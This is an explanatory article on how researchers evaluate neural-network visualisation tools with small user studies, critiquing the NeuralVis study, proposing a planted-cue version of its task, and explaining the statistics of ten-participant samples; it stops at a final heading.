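# Task-based user studies of neural network visualisation tools, and what about ten participants can show

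## How researchers test whether a visualisation tool helps

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "bus", through a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer works on the numbers from the layer before it. The units within a layer are called neurons, and the number a neuron produces for a particular input is its activation. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern these calculations, until the outputs mostly match a set of examples. The trained network may work very well, but no person chose its weights, and people learn little from reading a list of several million of them.

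Visualisation tools turn weights and activations into pictures. In a convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition, the activations form small grids that a tool can draw as heat maps. Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) explain in *CNN Explainer*, a paper on a browser-based teaching tool of the same name, that early layers pick out simple features such as edges and later layers pick out more complex ones such as car headlights. A student who clicks on a neuron in that tool sees an animation of how its activation is calculated from the previous layer. Other tools animate training or draw the network's structure as a diagram.

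Researchers often test whether a visualisation tool helps by running a task-based user study, in which participants carry out set tasks with the tool while the researchers record what they do, produce or say. Many of these studies have only about ten participants.

### Who the tools are for

"Help" means something different for each audience. Practitioners, who build, test or maintain machine learning models for work, want to find and fix faults. A tool has helped them if it leads them to improve a model, for example by relabelling bad training data or removing a useless layer. Researchers want to know what a network has learned, so a good tool leads them to an explanation that remains correct when they test it on new inputs. Learners want to understand how networks operate in general, and ideally they still understand it after they stop using the tool.

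*Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) examined 52 papers on visual tools for machine learning. Nearly half emphasised people's role in interpreting and assessing a model, and 15 emphasised debugging. Almost none specified what a user had to know beforehand, which makes it hard to tell which users a good result applies to.

A tool's usability depends on who uses it and in what setting. Brooke illustrates this with the early Unix command line in *SUS*, a retrospective on a questionnaire he devised in the 1980s. The two-letter commands suited computer scientists working on noisy teletypes that handled ten characters a second, but he considers the command line no longer usable outside that setting. Similarly, a visualisation tool that students enjoy may be of no use to an engineer with a failing model.

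### One session, from recruitment to interview

The CNN Explainer study is a useful example because it describes nearly every step. The researchers used mailing lists at a large university to recruit 16 students who wanted to learn about convolutional networks and did not know the tool. Campus recruitment is cheap, but it biases a sample against older and less educated people, according to MIT's *Experiment Design* (2018), a set of course notes. That bias hardly matters here because students are the intended users, but it matters more in studies where students stand in for professionals.

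Before the first participant arrives, careful researchers rehearse the whole study with a few colleagues, which is called a pilot, and obtain approval from an ethics committee. MIT's *User Testing* (2017) describes a test in which nobody had tried the tasks beforehand. The first task turned out to be impossible, and the observers laughed at their own mistake. The participant, who was on her first day in the job and had her boss in the room, thought they were laughing at her and began to cry.

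Each session then opens with consent. Participants learn the study's purpose, what the researchers will record, and that they may stop at any time. A good facilitator, the person who runs the session, also tells them that the researchers are testing the system, not the participants.

Next, participants usually need some training. Wang and colleagues gave each student a five-minute overview of convolutional networks and a three-minute tutorial on the tool. Training complicates the result, because a student who understands convolution at the end of the hour may have learned it from the tool or from the overview.

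In the main part of the session, participants explore the tool freely or complete set tasks. The CNN Explainer students explored freely, with a checklist of features to try. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) describes a small study with set tasks, which tested a tool for random forests, models made of many decision trees. Two experts first explored a practice dataset and then answered questions about another one, including which class the model misclassified most. This is a known-answer task because the researchers know the correct answer independently of the participant and the tool. A prompt such as "Tell us what you notice" has no such answer, so somebody must judge whether the participant noticed anything true.

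MIT recommends starting with an easy task to help participants relax. But if every task is easy, nearly everyone succeeds, and the results cannot show differences between tools or people. Researchers call this a ceiling effect.

Participants often think aloud, saying what they are thinking while they work. This lets researchers see why somebody pressed the wrong button, which a log of clicks cannot. But talking can also change how people work, making them slower and more deliberate. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) concluded from their think-aloud sessions that thinking aloud may lead people to put more mental effort into a decision than they otherwise would. Facilitators can also interfere by explaining a button before they have seen whether the participant would work it out.

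After the tasks, participants fill in a questionnaire. It consists mostly of rating items, which are statements that participants score on a fixed agreement scale, usually from 1 to 5, though Wang and colleagues used seven points. The best-known ready-made questionnaire is Brooke's System Usability Scale (SUS). It has ten items, alternately positive ("I thought the system was easy to use") and negative ("I found the system unnecessarily complex"), each with five boxes from strong disagreement to strong agreement. To calculate the score, the researcher takes the number of the marked box minus 1 for each positive item and 5 minus that number for each negative item, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by 2.5.

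The score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage. Brooke chose that range because managers would grasp it quickly. Somebody who marks the middle box ten times scores 50, while the average across thousands of responses is about 68, the usual benchmark. Brooke adds that the score does not show what makes a system good or bad, and that it correlates only modestly with how well people perform their tasks.

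The session ends with an interview, in which participants explain their ratings and suggest changes. The CNN Explainer sessions took about 50 minutes each, and every student received a $10 gift card. Participants tend to be polite in these interviews, and the experimenter is often the person who built the tool. MIT lists the wish to please the experimenter among the biases of self-report.

### Comparing the tool with something else

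A session of this kind can be part of a formative study, which researchers run to improve a design rather than to judge the finished tool. A list of the places where people got stuck is then a good result, even without a comparison. To claim that the tool is better than something else, researchers need a baseline, which is the other tool or ordinary working method they compare it with. For a debugging tool, a fair baseline might be the developer's usual code editor and error charts.

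Researchers can have each participant work under every condition (a within-subjects design) and compare people with themselves, or assign each participant to one condition (a between-subjects design) and compare groups. The main argument for the within-subjects design is that differences between people can easily hide a tool's effect. The fastest users may be ten times as fast as the slowest, according to MIT. A between-subjects study therefore usually needs more participants.

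In a within-subjects design, the order of the conditions affects the results, because people learn during the first condition and tire during the second. Researchers can randomise the order or counterbalance it so that each condition comes first equally often. They still have to give each participant a different puzzle in each condition, because someone who has found a bug once knows where it is.

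Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026), in *NeuroViz*, used a within-subjects design to compare their own tool, which animates a network's training, with six established ones. Thirty-one graduate students tried all seven in random order, for five to seven minutes each, and then filled in a questionnaire that included a SUS form for every tool. NeuroViz had the highest average, 80.97, narrowly ahead of TensorFlow Playground, a popular teaching tool, at 77.82. Random order was a sound precaution, but the students had to give 70 SUS answers after trying all the tools, partly from memory. Several of the rival tools also serve other purposes, such as displaying a network's structure without training it. Sharma and Rawassizadeh deliberately set no tasks, so that they could observe natural exploration. The scores are therefore evidence of how usable the tools seemed, not of what anyone could do with them.

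### Five claims that a study may support

Papers on visualisation tools often conclude that a tool "helps" or "is effective". This conclusion can mean any of five things, each of which requires different evidence.

1. People can operate the tool. Participants find the controls and complete basic steps without rescue.
2. People like it. They give it high ratings, praise it in interviews or ask to use it again.
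3. People understand the model better. They answer checkable questions about it more accurately than they did before, or than people without the tool do.
4. People perform a task better than with a baseline. They are more accurate or faster under otherwise equal conditions.
5. People's work on real models improves. The models that they build or repair in their own jobs turn out better than they would have without the tool.

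People can use a visualisation tool successfully and like it, yet still misunderstand the model. Suppose a team trains a network to tell buses from lorries, using photographs in which nearly all the buses stand on wet roads. The team knows that the trained network responds to the wet roads. Ten developers then try a new viewer that highlights the part of each photograph to which a chosen neuron responds. All ten bring up the right picture, which they could have done even if they found the viewer tedious, and they rate it 4.6 out of 5. When asked what the network relies on, eight wrongly answer "the wheels", because the highlighted area covers the bottom of every photograph.

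Even if all ten had said "wet roads", another group given only a folder of the network's mistakes might have said so just as quickly, since a folder full of buses on dry roads is a strong hint. And if the group with the viewer had done better, the developers would still return to networks with hundreds of categories, where nobody has planted a simple fault and most errors may come from mislabelled photographs that the viewer does not reveal.

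*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. In a between-subjects design, 42 of them saw a chart of the chatbot's likely personality traits, computed from the language model's activations. They rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, but they revised their instructions no more often than the others, ended up with similar chatbots and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. The paper suggests that the task may have been too easy and the session too short for a benefit to appear, which is possible. Confidence is also a weak measure of understanding. Participants predicted the chatbot's traits only before they saw the chart, so the study could not show whether the chart made their predictions more accurate.

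Testing people directly can reveal what their ratings miss. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people reported satisfaction even with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but give the reader nothing to use, and satisfaction correlated only weakly with high test scores. Free exploration can also leave understanding untested. One student using CNN Explainer uploaded a photograph of a pizza with bell peppers, and the network gave "ladybug" a probability of 0.2. He guessed that a red dot was responsible. The guess was reasonable, and he might have checked it by painting over the dot, but on its own it shows engagement more than understanding. Wang and colleagues suspect that CNN Explainer's animations help students confirm ideas about convolution, but say that only a controlled experiment could test this.

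Even a good test of understanding may not predict how well people perform the actual task. Buçinca and colleagues showed people pictures of meals with a simulated AI system's advice on whether the fat content exceeded a given level. The advice came with either examples of similar meals or a list of recognised ingredients as an explanation. In one experiment, participants predicted what the system would decide, which is a common test of whether people understand a model. They preferred the examples and trusted them more. In another experiment, participants judged the fat content themselves. They preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but caught the system's errors better with the examples, so a researcher who relied on preference in this experiment would have chosen the design that was worse for catching errors.

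The five claims do not have to hold in a fixed order, and a tool can improve performance while leaving its users less satisfied. *Graphionale* (2026) compares showing a language model's reasoning as a graph with showing it as text. On verbal problems, people using the graphs were less prone to over-trust the model and better at correcting its errors, but they were less satisfied. On visual puzzles, people using the graphs were more satisfied but worse at judging when to trust the model.

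Ratings are still useful. People abandon tools they dislike, and Brooke points out that satisfaction is easier to compare across unlike systems than task success is. Ratings and task results also sometimes agree. *VERA* (2026) describes a dashboard for assessing language models in light of the European Union's AI Act, which nine users rated 4.36 out of 5 for usefulness. The paper also reports a test in which six people each answered six questions with the dashboard and six without it. Together they got 26 of 36 right with it and 13 of 36 without it, a difference in performance that the rating alone could not have shown.

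Showing that a tool improves work on real models is harder, because researchers must follow what people do after they gain an insight. In Subramonyam and Hullman's survey, only about a third of the papers described or measured how any resulting change affected a model. More often, the papers presented a few cases, usually one to three, in which the tool seemed to help. Subramonyam and Hullman call such a case an existence proof, because it shows that the tool can be useful at least once. To show that the tool improves the work on average, researchers would need more cases and a baseline for what the same experts would have done without it.

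## The NeuralVis study of ten students

NeuralVis is a web-based tool for software engineers who want to understand a trained image classifier. In *NeuralVis*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2019) tested it by giving ten students an hour to complete four tasks. All ten finished, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the tool can help developers identify the critical features that determine a network's predictions. That conclusion is about understanding, but most of what they report is evidence only that people can operate the tool.

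### Comparing images and freezing filters

NeuralVis uses an existing library, TensorSpace, to draw a trained network as a three-dimensional stack of layers, which the user can spin, zoom and expand. The user uploads an image, or draws one on a sketchpad, and the tool displays each layer's output. It can also generate adversarial examples, which are images altered so that the network misclassifies them. Zhang and colleagues also added two ways of making comparisons.

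NeuralVis lets an engineer compare the intermediate outputs of two images side by side. According to the paper, an engineer can hardly tell from a single image's outputs why the network got it wrong, but may notice where those outputs differ from another image's. An obvious pair to compare is a photograph and its adversarial copy.

The other is to freeze filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image, or across the outputs of the previous layer. At each position the network multiplies the numbers under the grid by the weights and adds up the products, so the result is large wherever the local pattern matches the filter (a vertical edge, say). The results form a new grid, the feature map, which NeuralVis draws as a picture. A layer has many filters, and the next layer combines their maps in a weighted sum. Freezing filter k removes its term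 from that sum:

output = f( Σ wⱼaⱼ + b ), summed over every filter j except k

Here aⱼ is the map from filter j, wⱼ are the weights the next layer applies to it, b is a constant, and f is the function the layer applies to the total. When the user clicks on a filter, it turns grey and NeuralVis recalculates the later layers without it.

A bright feature map shows only that a filter responded to something. Freezing the filter can show that it affected a prediction, for example if the network classifies a photograph as a truck with the filter active and as a ship with it frozen. The user still does not know what in the photograph the filter responded to. If the prediction stays the same, the filter may still have contributed, because other filters can have the same effect.

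### The four tasks

The participants were ten master's students of software engineering, who worked in browsers on their own laptops. They used two networks. LeNet, a small, early convolutional network, was trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Zhang and colleagues chose MNIST because participants could easily draw digits themselves. VGG-12, a deeper network, was trained to sort the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories, such as trucks, ships and frogs. The participants took part in an interview after the tasks.

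Zhang and colleagues mention no training session or questionnaire, and they do not report how much the students already knew about neural networks. This prior knowledge matters because a student who has taken a deep learning course may be able to describe LeNet from memory. Sharma and Rawassizadeh did ask their 31 students about their experience. 39% described their experience with machine learning models as advanced, and 61% had used a visualisation tool for neural networks before.

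In *A practical guide to controlled experiments of software engineering tools*, Ko, LaToza and Burnett (2013) say that researchers measuring task success must decide which end state counts, how they will recognise it, and how to explain it to participants. Zhang and colleagues give no explicit success criteria, so a reader has to infer them from the results.

Task 1 was to describe the structure of both networks, including the layers, their specifications and how they connect. All ten students managed it. The task has a known answer, since the researchers know how many layers LeNet has, but NeuralVis displays the structure as soon as the user selects a model, so participants could read the answer off the screen. The task therefore tests whether the diagram is legible, which is useful to know, but not whether participants understand how the network behaves.

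For task 2, the students drew digits on the sketchpad and had LeNet predict the labels. They all finished within several seconds. Success seems to have meant getting a prediction, whether or not it was right.

In Task 3, students had to use the comparison feature to describe the differences between LeNet's intermediate outputs for two inputs. Zhang and colleagues report that the participants said "they can tell the feature that influences the final output". The participants were expressing confidence that they could identify an influential feature, whereas the task was to describe differences. Two different digits will almost always produce different feature maps, so nearly any description of a difference will be true. Working out which difference made the network output 7 instead of 1 is much harder. The paper gives no examples of the descriptions and doesn't explain how anyone judged them.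 They could have been scored, as in a debugging study by Ko and colleagues, where developers explained a software failure in writing and judges marked the explanations against the repair the project had adopted.

Task 4 was to highlight the critical features in the original image that determined VGG-12's prediction. This task matches the paper's main conclusion, but the paper gives no separate result for it. Right after the students' comment on task 3, Zhang and colleagues write that they analysed everyone's submissions and found that participants considered some filters important and others useless, which "proves that NeuralVis brings them intuition" about the importance of neurons. This may be the result of task 4, but if so, it doesn't address what the task asked for, because the task was about parts of the image and filters are parts of the network. A student might correctly mark the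 wheels of a truck without knowing which filter responds to them, or pick out an influential filter without knowing what it responds to.

### From finished tasks to critical features

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion rests on two observations: everyone finished in time, and everyone singled out some filters.

Finishing in time is weak evidence because of the ceiling effect. A student who only followed the menus would have succeeded, as would one who understood the network. Zhang and colleagues could have given another ten students TensorBoard, an established tool that draws a network as a diagram of boxes and arrows. If all of them had also described LeNet correctly, Task 1 would have shown no difference between the tools, even if one was much better for harder questions. An hour is also a generous limit for a set of tasks that includes one lasting several seconds. Ko and colleagues recommend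 piloting tasks to gauge their difficulty, and point out that it can be an advantage if some participants fail. They also warn of a floor effect, in which a task is so hard that nobody finishes it with any tool.

Willing students can easily get perfect scores when testing a new tool. *InterVLS* (2023) describes another study with ten graduate students, who had to adjust a stand-in model until it outperformed the original at recognising bicycles and then television monitors. All ten succeeded, and success was at least measurable. But the study had no comparison, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the tool's particular design. A perfect score also doesn't establish how many people can use a tool, because ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%.

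The highlighted filters are even weaker evidence. Ten people asked to mark the important filters in a layer will mark some and leave others, whether they understand the network, choose the brightest pictures, or guess. The study would have found that students considered some filters important and others useless even if freezing the marked filters changed the prediction no more often than freezing the same number of others. Agreement among the students would be a little more convincing, though they might all have been drawn to the same bright pictures. The tool could already freeze filters, so Zhang and colleagues could have frozen the ones each student marked and counted how often the prediction changed, but they report no such test.

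The study also has no baseline, and people can discover a surprising amount about a network without a special tool. In *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, which differ in the position of their arms. They also made colour and rotation predictive of the animal, and trained a network on the pictures. Thirty people saw only a grid of pictures sorted by the network's score. Of these, 83% correctly judged that the network used arm position, 43% found the colour bias and 47% found the rotation bias. If half of a new tool's users had found the colour bias, the result might have looked respectable without this baseline, but it would have been barely better than the grid's 43%.

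Zhang and colleagues call the ten students "developers" when they report that everyone finished, and engineers in the conclusion. Software engineering students are reasonable participants for a tool of this kind, and Ko and colleagues accept students whose skills match those of the intended users. Whether working engineers would do as well would need to be tested separately. According to Ko and colleagues, the main objection to students is that many of them have too little programming experience to represent a tool's intended users. Ko and colleagues also warn that students may help to produce the result they think is expected, for instance when they come from the researchers' own university. Zhang and colleagues do not report where their students came from.

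The same concern applies to the interviews, which the paper covers in two sentences, one saying that they took place and one giving the findings. According to Zhang and colleagues, the feedback shows that comparing intermediate outputs is critical for analysing a network's behaviour. They report no questions, quotations, complaints or numbers, so readers cannot tell how many of the ten students held this view. The students may also have favoured NeuralVis because they believed that the interviewer had designed it. Ko and colleagues cite an experiment in which interviewees with that belief were 2.5 times more likely to prefer a technology, even when it was the inferior one.

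### What a four-page tool paper is for

Zhang and colleagues presented NeuralVis in the demonstrations track of ASE 2019, a software engineering conference, and did not intend their paper to be a full experiment. Submissions were limited to four pages, including figures and references, and NeuralVis had a ten-minute slot at the conference. Under the call for papers, only submissions on mature tools were expected to include validation results, while those on early prototypes could describe a plan for a future study. The review criteria were relevance, technical soundness, originality, the use of earlier literature and the quality of any video, code or data, and did not include evidence from users.

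The study was slightly better than usual for the field. Ko and colleagues reviewed software engineering papers published from 2001 to 2011 and found that in 62% of the studies where people used a new tool, the users were its inventors. The median number of participants was ten. They also mention an argument from research on human-computer interaction that requiring an experiment before publication can discourage people from building new things.

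The study succeeds as a demonstration of feasibility. Ten recruited students opened two networks on ten different laptops and completed four activities in an hour, so a serious fault in the interface would probably have shown up. The thin account of the interviews is excusable given the page limit, but the word "proves" and the conclusion about critical features are not, because a more careful conclusion would have taken no more room. Zhang and colleagues could have written that all ten students were able to use the tool, and that nobody had yet checked whether the features they identified were the right ones.

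### Task 4 with a known answer

Task 4 is hard to score because nobody knows which features VGG-12 uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network to rely on a feature they choose. The following version keeps NeuralVis, VGG-12 and CIFAR-10. Its numbers are invented unless a study is named.

Before training, the researchers plant a cue in the CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 by 32 pixels. They paste a yellow square, six pixels by six, at a random position in every photograph of a truck. They also paste blue squares of the same size into a tenth of the photographs in every category. The yellow square now predicts "truck" and the blue square predicts nothing, so a student who marks whatever looks odd will often be wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in a similar way in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.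 In one case they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate bone age.

Researchers who plant a cue should check that the network uses it, because the network may ignore it or use it less than they expect. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested this with the block animals by changing one attribute at a time. Changing the shape of the blocks, which they had linked to the type of animal, reversed 3.9% of the network's predictions. Changing the background colour, which they had not linked to anything, reversed 2.6%. Only a further analysis showed that shape pushed predictions in a consistent direction and background colour did not.

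The researchers can use Adebayo and colleagues' "spurious score" for the yellow square. They add the square to photographs that lack it and that the network does not classify as trucks, then calculate the share that switch to "truck". If 900 of 1,000 switch, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues treated a network as reliant on a cue only if the score was above 0.85, and as free of the cue only if it was below 0.1. The blue square should therefore score below 0.1.

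Adding a network without the fault would guard against false alarms. The researchers would train another VGG-12 on photographs in which yellow squares are equally common in all ten categories, and check that its score is below 0.1. Students would then see trucks with yellow squares in both networks, but the square would matter in only one. False alarms are a danger with visual explanations. Adebayo and colleagues found that several common highlighting methods marked a planted cue even in networks that did not rely on it.

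The tutorial for the new task 4 should not mention squares. It should use other cues, as Sixt and colleagues' tutorial videos did. Participants who have been warned about a cue only have to confirm it, which is much easier than discovering it. In a study with 200 participants, Adebayo and colleagues told only some of them about the possible cues. None of the three kinds of explanation led the uninformed participants to conclusively reject the faulty networks, but one kind did for those who knew what to look for.

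Each student looks at twelve photographs containing a yellow square and draws a box around the part they think determined the prediction. The score is the area shared by the box and the square, divided by the total area they cover. The researchers set a pass mark of 0.5 before the study. The square covers 36 pixels, so an eight-by-eight-pixel box that contains all of it scores 36/64, or 0.56, and passes. A box around the entire photograph scores 36/1,024, or about 0.04, and fails. A box that reaches the pass mark counts as a hit with the faulty network and as a false alarm with the other network. A student who marks every yellow square would therefore have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, and would have shown no understanding of either network.

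It would be sensible to check that NeuralVis's feature maps show some sign of the yellow square before recruiting any students, who can hardly find it there otherwise. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a similar check in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted small patches in an image classifier's training data and compared the regions highlighted by 16 methods with the patches' true locations. Few of the methods clearly outperformed a simple edge detector.

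Students using NeuralVis also list five filters that they think respond to the decisive region. The researchers freeze these five and calculate the spurious score again. Suppose it falls from 0.90 to 0.30, while freezing five randomly chosen filters from the same layers only lowers it to 0.88. If the network still recognises ordinary photographs from the other nine categories about as well as before, the listed filters were responsible for much of the square's influence. If the score hardly moves, the student may have been wrong, but the network may also have spread its response over dozens of filters. The researchers should therefore look for an effective set of five themselves before they count the result as a student's error.

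Students should also do the same task without NeuralVis. In this condition, they see the same photographs in a grid, sorted by the network's score for "truck", and draw the same kind of boxes. Some of the photographs should show frogs and ships with yellow squares that the network misclassifies as trucks, because an attentive person could learn a lot from them. Every student works under both conditions, with a different planted cue in each, and half of them start with the grid. The comparison uses only the boxes, because people without NeuralVis cannot see any filters.

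The grid may be difficult to beat. Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people online and showed each of them either a sorted grid of 50 pictures or one of two more advanced explanations. The participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. After exclusions, people with the grid were right 80.8% of the time. People who saw counterfactuals, pictures altered step by step to change the network's prediction, were right 84.5% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. The third group saw pictures with highlighted regions that the researchers had derived from the network's internal activations. These highlights misled people, who were right only 32.2% of the time, although guessing would have given 50%. NeuralVis's feature maps are different from these highlights, but they also come from internal activations.

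A placebo condition would show whether students benefit from the content of the display or just from having something technical to look at. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a study with 1,150 participants in which one group received uninformative heat maps. That group was worse at predicting the network's decisions than people who received no explanation. A placebo version of NeuralVis could display the feature maps of an untrained network.

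The researchers would still have to adjust the difficulty, perhaps by making the square smaller or fainter until some pilot participants miss it. Tasks with planted cues can produce scores well above chance and well below 100%. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reports that crowd workers in Casper and colleagues' earlier benchmark picked the planted trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

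A yellow square is cruder than most faults that networks pick up by themselves, and Casper and colleagues caution that success with planted faults is only one kind of evidence for a tool. They also planted a subtler fault by relabelling photographs that already contained a fork as "cicada", so that the network learned the false association without a pasted patch. If a tool helps students find the yellow square, researchers could test it on this kind of fault next. Sixt and colleagues estimate that repeating their online study with one explanation and the grid would cost about £1,400. Students who understand filters would be harder to recruit than online volunteers, but a study of this size would need far fewer of them.

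## What ten participants can and cannot establish

All ten students in the NeuralVis study finished their tasks. The next ten might have done worse, though basic probability puts a limit on how much worse. Similar calculations apply when one participant runs into a problem, when eight out of ten prefer the new tool, or when people work faster with it than with a baseline. A study with ten people is good at exposing common faults in a design, but it can rarely show that one tool is better than another unless the difference is very large.

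The calculations assume that participants resemble a random sample of the tool's intended users and that they work independently. Neither assumption is safe in practice, and a larger sample does not make them safer.

### Ten successes out of ten

If a share p of all users can complete a task, the chance that ten independent participants all complete it is p^10. For a task that 90% of users can do, this is 0.9^10, or 35%. For one that 80% can do, it is 11%, and for one that half can do, it is about 0.1%. If all ten succeed, a true success rate of 50% is therefore very hard to believe, but 80% is still quite possible.

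A confidence interval expresses this reasoning as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For completion rates, the exact two-sided 95% method sets the lower limit at the success rate that would give a result at least this good only 2.5% of the time. If all ten participants succeed, the lower limit p satisfies p^10 = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69. The interval therefore runs from about 69% to 100%.

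One failure widens the interval considerably. Nine successes in ten give an interval of 55% to almost 100%, and eight give 44% to 97%. Researchers who want a lower limit of 90% need 36 participants and no failures.

Comparing a tool with a baseline is harder still. Suppose that all ten people finish with the new tool, while six out of ten finish in a separate group with the baseline. Researchers usually judge such a result by its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the tools were equally good. By convention, they call the result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Fisher's exact test, which counts the ways the four failures could have fallen among the twenty people, gives p = 0.087. If only five people finish with the baseline, p falls to 0.033. So even when everyone finishes with the new tool, the difference is significant only if at least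 half of the baseline group fails, which is unlikely if the baseline is any good.

### Five users and 85% of the problems

Ten participants are much better at revealing problems, because a problem only has to show up once. If it affects a share p of users, each participant has a chance of 1 − p of missing it. The chance that all n participants miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is:

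1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of users affected | 5 participants | 10 participants | 20 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 31% | 84% | 98% | over 99% |

Suppose 31% of users misread a viewer's colour scale, thinking that dark areas are inactive when they are the most active. Ten participants would almost certainly expose this fault, but they would probably miss a confusing label that only 5% of users misread. MeasuringU, a usability research firm, says that the problems a study can find also depend on its tasks and population. For example, participants won't misread the label if no task involves it.

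Seeing a problem once also reveals little about how common it is. If one of ten participants runs into it, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of users affected is 0.3% to 45%.

The figure of 31% comes from *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993), a well-known paper on how many users to test. To predict how many of an interface's problems a test would find, Nielsen and Landauer multiplied the formula by N, the total number of problems, and replaced p with λ, the chance that an average participant reveals an average problem. They fitted this model to thirteen datasets, five from user tests and eight from evaluators who inspected an interface for faults, and found an average λ of 0.31.

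If each user finds 31% of the problems on average, five users find 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%. *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) gives this figure as 85%. Nielsen accepted that finding nearly all the problems takes at least fifteen users. But he argued that a team with the money for fifteen should run three tests with five users each and redesign the interface between tests, because some fixes fail and others create new problems. His argument is about formative studies, and it doesn't support calling a finished tool usable after one test with five people.

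The original cost-benefit analysis was also less clear-cut than the slogan. Nielsen and Landauer assumed that a test costs $3,000 plus $1,000 per user and that each problem found is worth $15,000. Under those assumptions, the return per dollar peaked at about three users, but testing fifteen was still worthwhile if the team had only one design to evaluate.

λ also varies widely around its average of 0.31. It was 0.58 when people with expertise in both usability and voice systems inspected a telephone banking service, but only 0.12 when ordinary users tested an office suite. At 0.12, five users find 47% of the problems and ten find 72%. Fifteen people tested the office suite and revealed 145 problems, but 76 of these were each found by only one person, which suggests that many more remained.

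Problems within a single product also differ in how many users they affect. Nielsen and Landauer knew this but argued that one average rate could stand for all of them. An average gives the right total number of sightings but overestimates the number of different problems found, because many sightings are repeats of the common problems. Suppose half of a tool's problems affect 57% of users each and the other half affect 5%, for an average of 31%. Five participants would then find about 99% of the common problems and 23% of the rare ones, or 61% overall, rather than the 84% predicted from the average rate. Ten participants would find 70% rather than the predicted 98%.

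The best-known criticism of the five-user rule came from Spool and Schroeder (2001), who had 49 people test four websites, according to *Reviewing and Extending the Five-User Assumption* (Borsci, Macredie and colleagues, 2013). In one test, described in Perfetti's *Eight is Not Enough*, 18 people who had bought music online before received money to buy CDs of their choice from an online music shop. They ran into 247 obstacles, and each person added more than five new ones. The first five people found only 35% of the problems. Perfetti estimates that the site had over 600 in total.

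These numbers are stronger evidence against the value of λ than against the formula. If the 35% is a share of the 247 obstacles, the first five people found about 86, or 14% of 600. The formula predicts that share for a λ of 0.03. With the same λ, it predicts that 18 people would find 42%, and the actual figure was 41%. This agreement is weaker support for the formula than it seems, because the total of 600 is an estimate and may come from a similar formula. With a λ this low, ten people would find only about a quarter of the problems.

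Perfetti attributes the difference to the tasks, because no two people looked for the same product or approached the site in the same way. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* also warns against using the formula for open-ended exploration. The students using the visualisation tool CNN Explainer explored it freely, so each may have visited a different part of the interface, whereas ten people given the same tasks all go through the same screens.

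Even when the average is right, how many problems a small study finds depends partly on luck. In *Beyond the five-user assumption*, Faulkner (2003) tested 60 people on a time-sheet system and then drew random smaller sets from them. Fox (2015) reports in *The Science of Usability Testing* that sets of five found 85% of the problems on average, the same figure Nielsen gave. But the best set found 99% and the worst only 55%. With ten people the average rose to 95%, and even the worst set found about 80%. Borsci and colleagues object that other researchers cannot analyse Faulkner's raw data, but the US Food and Drug Administration used her figures in draft guidance that recommends 15 participants for tests of medical devices.

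The number of problems found may not be the right measure anyway. Woolrych and Cockton (2001), in *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, re-examined some of their own data and found that the formula held for simple counts, but that small samples could be highly misleading about how frequent and severe the problems were. Observers add another source of error. Fox describes an experiment in which four evaluators watched videos of the same test sessions and together identified 93 problems. Only 20% of these were noticed by all four evaluators, and 46% were noticed by only one. A second observer may therefore help as much as several extra participants.

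Schroeder himself later wrote in *Usability Myths Need Reality Checks* that the results of a small test are partial but still accurate, and that neither Nielsen and Landauer nor the other early researchers ever said five users were enough for all software. If three out of ten participants misread a heat map, the heat map has a problem, even if the study missed other problems.

### Eight out of ten prefer the new tool

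Ten people try a new tool and a baseline, and each says which they prefer. If the tools were equally attractive, each answer would be like a coin toss, and all 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of answers would be equally likely. Exactly nine people choose the new tool in ten of these sets, and all ten choose it in one. A two-sided sign test also counts the equally lopsided results in favour of the baseline, so the p-value for nine out of ten is 2 × 11 / 1,024 = 0.021. For eight out of ten it is 2 × 56 / 1,024 = 0.109.

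The verdict therefore depends on one person. A majority of eight out of ten is less convincing than it sounds, because two equally attractive tools would produce a split at least that uneven in about one in nine studies of this size.

The test also misses many real preferences. If 75% of all users would prefer the new tool, the chance that at least nine out of ten participants choose it is only 24%. This chance is the study's statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Reaching 80% power, the usual target, takes 30 participants.

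Adding participants does not help if people choose a tool to please the researcher. Suppose that two tools are equally good, but five people choose the researcher's for every two who choose the other, as in the experiment that Ko and colleagues cited. The researcher's tool would then win by a statistically significant margin in about 17% of studies with ten participants and about 99% of studies with a hundred. The larger study measures the effect of politeness more precisely, and a careless researcher will report that effect as a preference for the tool.

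### How large a difference ten people can detect

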